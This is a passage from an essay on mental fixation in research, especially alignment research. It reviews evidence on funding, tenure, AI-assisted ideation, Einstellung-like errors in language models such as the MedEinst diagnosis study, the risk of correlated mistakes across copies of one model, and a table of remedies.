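Funders may also find it hard to pay for risky work. In Musser (2026), *Risky Business*, the biologist Carl Bergstrom points out that funders who judge research before it happens tend to choose projects likely to succeed. A European programme for high-risk research boasted that 80% of its projects had led to major advances, which suggests they weren't very risky. Bergstrom would prefer to fund people and judge their work afterwards.

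Job security like tenure might reduce entrenchment, though few alignment researchers have it. Musser describes a study of about 13,000 American academics in science and engineering. After getting tenure, those in fields where people mostly work alone, such as mathematics, published less but branched out more, while those in laboratory sciences published at the same rate or faster. Tenure was not assigned at random, so some may have branched out because they were further into their careers.

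### Using AI to widen the search

AI systems can suggest methods that a researcher has never used. *FlexMind* (Yang, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built on language models that sorts ideas into categories, lists the drawbacks of each idea and proposes ways to fix them. In a controlled study with 20 design and engineering professionals, those who used FlexMind explored ideas in more depth than those who used ChatGPT, without considering a narrower range. Domain experts also rated the FlexMind users' ideas more highly. The study compared two AI tools, so it can't show whether either is better than working without AI.

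De Freitas and colleagues warn that careless use of language models can make fixation worse. The models tend to produce typical ideas, and people who read them may find it harder to think of others. Different users of the same model also get similar ideas. Asking the model to answer as a particular kind of person can make its ideas more varied, so Mira could ask it how someone who had never heard of sparse coding would detect lies. Prompting a model to revise its ideas so that they differ more from each other also works. The same instruction has almost no effect on people, which is further evidence against relying on warnings.

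AI may already be narrowing science as a whole. A 2026 Nature study of 41 million papers estimates that AI use shrinks the range of topics by about 5%. As Musser describes the study, scientists who used AI published more than three times as many papers as those who didn't and advanced faster in their careers, but their work favoured established fields over new ideas.

This is a correlation, and AI is most useful where data are plentiful, so scientists in established fields have more reason to use it. The study also covers several decades, and much of the AI in it predates chatbots. But if the effect is real, it resembles streetlighting, because each scientist benefits from working where the tools work best while the field explores less.

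### Do language models have mental sets?

A mental set is the habit behind the Einstellung effect. Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025), in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, looked for one in three language models. They gave the models sums that needed several steps and sums with a shortcut, in different orders. The order did not change how many steps the models took on the problems they solved. The researchers still interpret their results as a sign of mental sets, because the models took more steps when told to reason step by step. That is weak evidence, since the instruction asked for steps and there were only six problems of each kind.

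Newer studies have found something closer to the human effect. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and concluded that they respond to how a problem looks rather than to what it requires. None of the models used extended reasoning, which might have helped them. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) adds that models tend to favour information that agrees with the earlier conversation.

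In the largest test, *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 AI systems 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions. The second description in each pair was nearly the same as the first, but the researchers had changed the details that distinguish one disease from a similar one, so the correct diagnosis was different.

OpenAI's GPT-5 diagnosed the first patient correctly in about 54 of every 100 pairs. In those pairs, it repeated the old diagnosis for the second patient 28 times, found the new one 16 times and gave some other answer 10 times. The trap rate, which is the share of repeated diagnoses, was therefore 52% (28 out of 54) for GPT-5, compared with 61% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

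Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models are more likely to fall into the trap. But GPT-5 got both patients right more often than any other system except the team's own. Similarly, the bridge experts' play suffered more than the novices' when the rules changed, but the experts still played better. No doctors took the test, so it is unclear whether people would do better.

The team's own system makes a model check what evidence each disease should produce and whether the patient has it. This cut one model's trap rate from 43% to 38%, and to 34% when the system also learned from training cases. Two systems that combine several AI agents did little better than the model alone, with rates of 40% and 42%.

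### Would AI researchers inherit their developers' habits?

AI systems already do some alignment research and probably pick up some of the field's habits. They learn from published papers, which cover popular methods in far more detail than neglected ones. Developers may also train them to produce proposals that existing researchers rate highly. De Freitas and colleagues warn that an AI system trained on a panel's past decisions will repeat the panel's biases on a larger scale. They recommend training on how ideas turned out instead, but in alignment it may take years to find out whether an idea worked.

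Nobody appears to have measured whether AI systems prefer their own developers' research agendas. A simple test would be to give models from several companies the same problem and see whether each suggests the methods its developer's safety team publishes.

AI systems also lack some of the usual reasons for sticking to a method. One that can both write proofs and run experiments has less of a comparative advantage in either, and it has no job that depends on a grant for sparse coding. Researchers can also run a test that is impossible with people. They can run the same model twice, once with a long record of work on sparse coding in its context and once without, and see whether the record changes its choice of method.

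The greater danger is that many copies of one model will make the same mistake. Suppose ten human researchers each have a 30% chance of overlooking a good method, independently of one another. The chance that all ten overlook it is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If the ten are instead copies of one model that always miss the same methods, the chance stays at 30%. Real people aren't independent either, particularly if they trained together, but replacing a varied group with copies of one model could still leave the field with a much narrower range of approaches. Using models from different developers would help only if those models tend to make different mistakes.

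### What changing course costs

The most obvious drawback of switching methods is that researchers get less done while they learn the new one, and that loss is hard to justify if the new method is only slightly better.

A group that changes course readily will also abandon some work that needed more time. Suppose that 20 out of 100 approaches would eventually succeed, but after a year, 12 of those 20 and 76 of the other 80 have no results. A group that drops every approach without results would stop 76 hopeless projects, but also 12 good ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the value of a success compared with a year of wasted work. In alignment, where one success could matter enormously, it may be better to let some hopeless projects continue.

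A field of flexible researchers may also end up working on the same thing, if everyone responds to each new result by moving to the method that looks best. The few interpretability researchers who kept studying neurons may have looked stubborn, but the field was better off for having them.

It therefore makes sense to try remedies with small downsides first, and to aim those with larger downsides at groups rather than individuals. A researcher who spends an afternoon on a rival method loses little even if the old method was right.

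| Remedy | Quality of evidence | Main cost | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warnings | Several trials with mixed results | Almost none | Not thinking of an alternative |
| Showing people what they missed | One small trial | An hour or so | Not thinking of an alternative |
| Removing the familiar method | Good in chess, untested in research | Lost work if the method was right | Not thinking of an alternative |
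| Breaks | Many trials, but doubtful for experts | Little | Not thinking of an alternative |
| Arguing the opposite case | Experiments with students | Minutes | Dismissing a known alternative |
| Humility and learning goals | One small survey | Little | Fear of looking incompetent |
| Changing tasks and outside interests | Theory only | Lost specialisation | Overly stable schemas |
| Mixed teams | One small experiment | Time to coordinate | Blind spots within a team |
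| Outsider contests | Large observational study | Prizes and judging | Blind spots shared by a field |
| Programmes for other disciplines | No comparative evidence | Mentors' time | Blind spots shared by a field |
| Adversarial collaboration | Individual cases | Months of joint work | Explaining away contrary results |
| Separate communities | Simulations only | Duplicated work | A field that settles too early |
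| Portfolio funding | Theory only | More salaries | Too many people on one approach |
| AI assistance | Small trials, with signs of narrowing | Similar ideas across users | Not thinking of an alternative |
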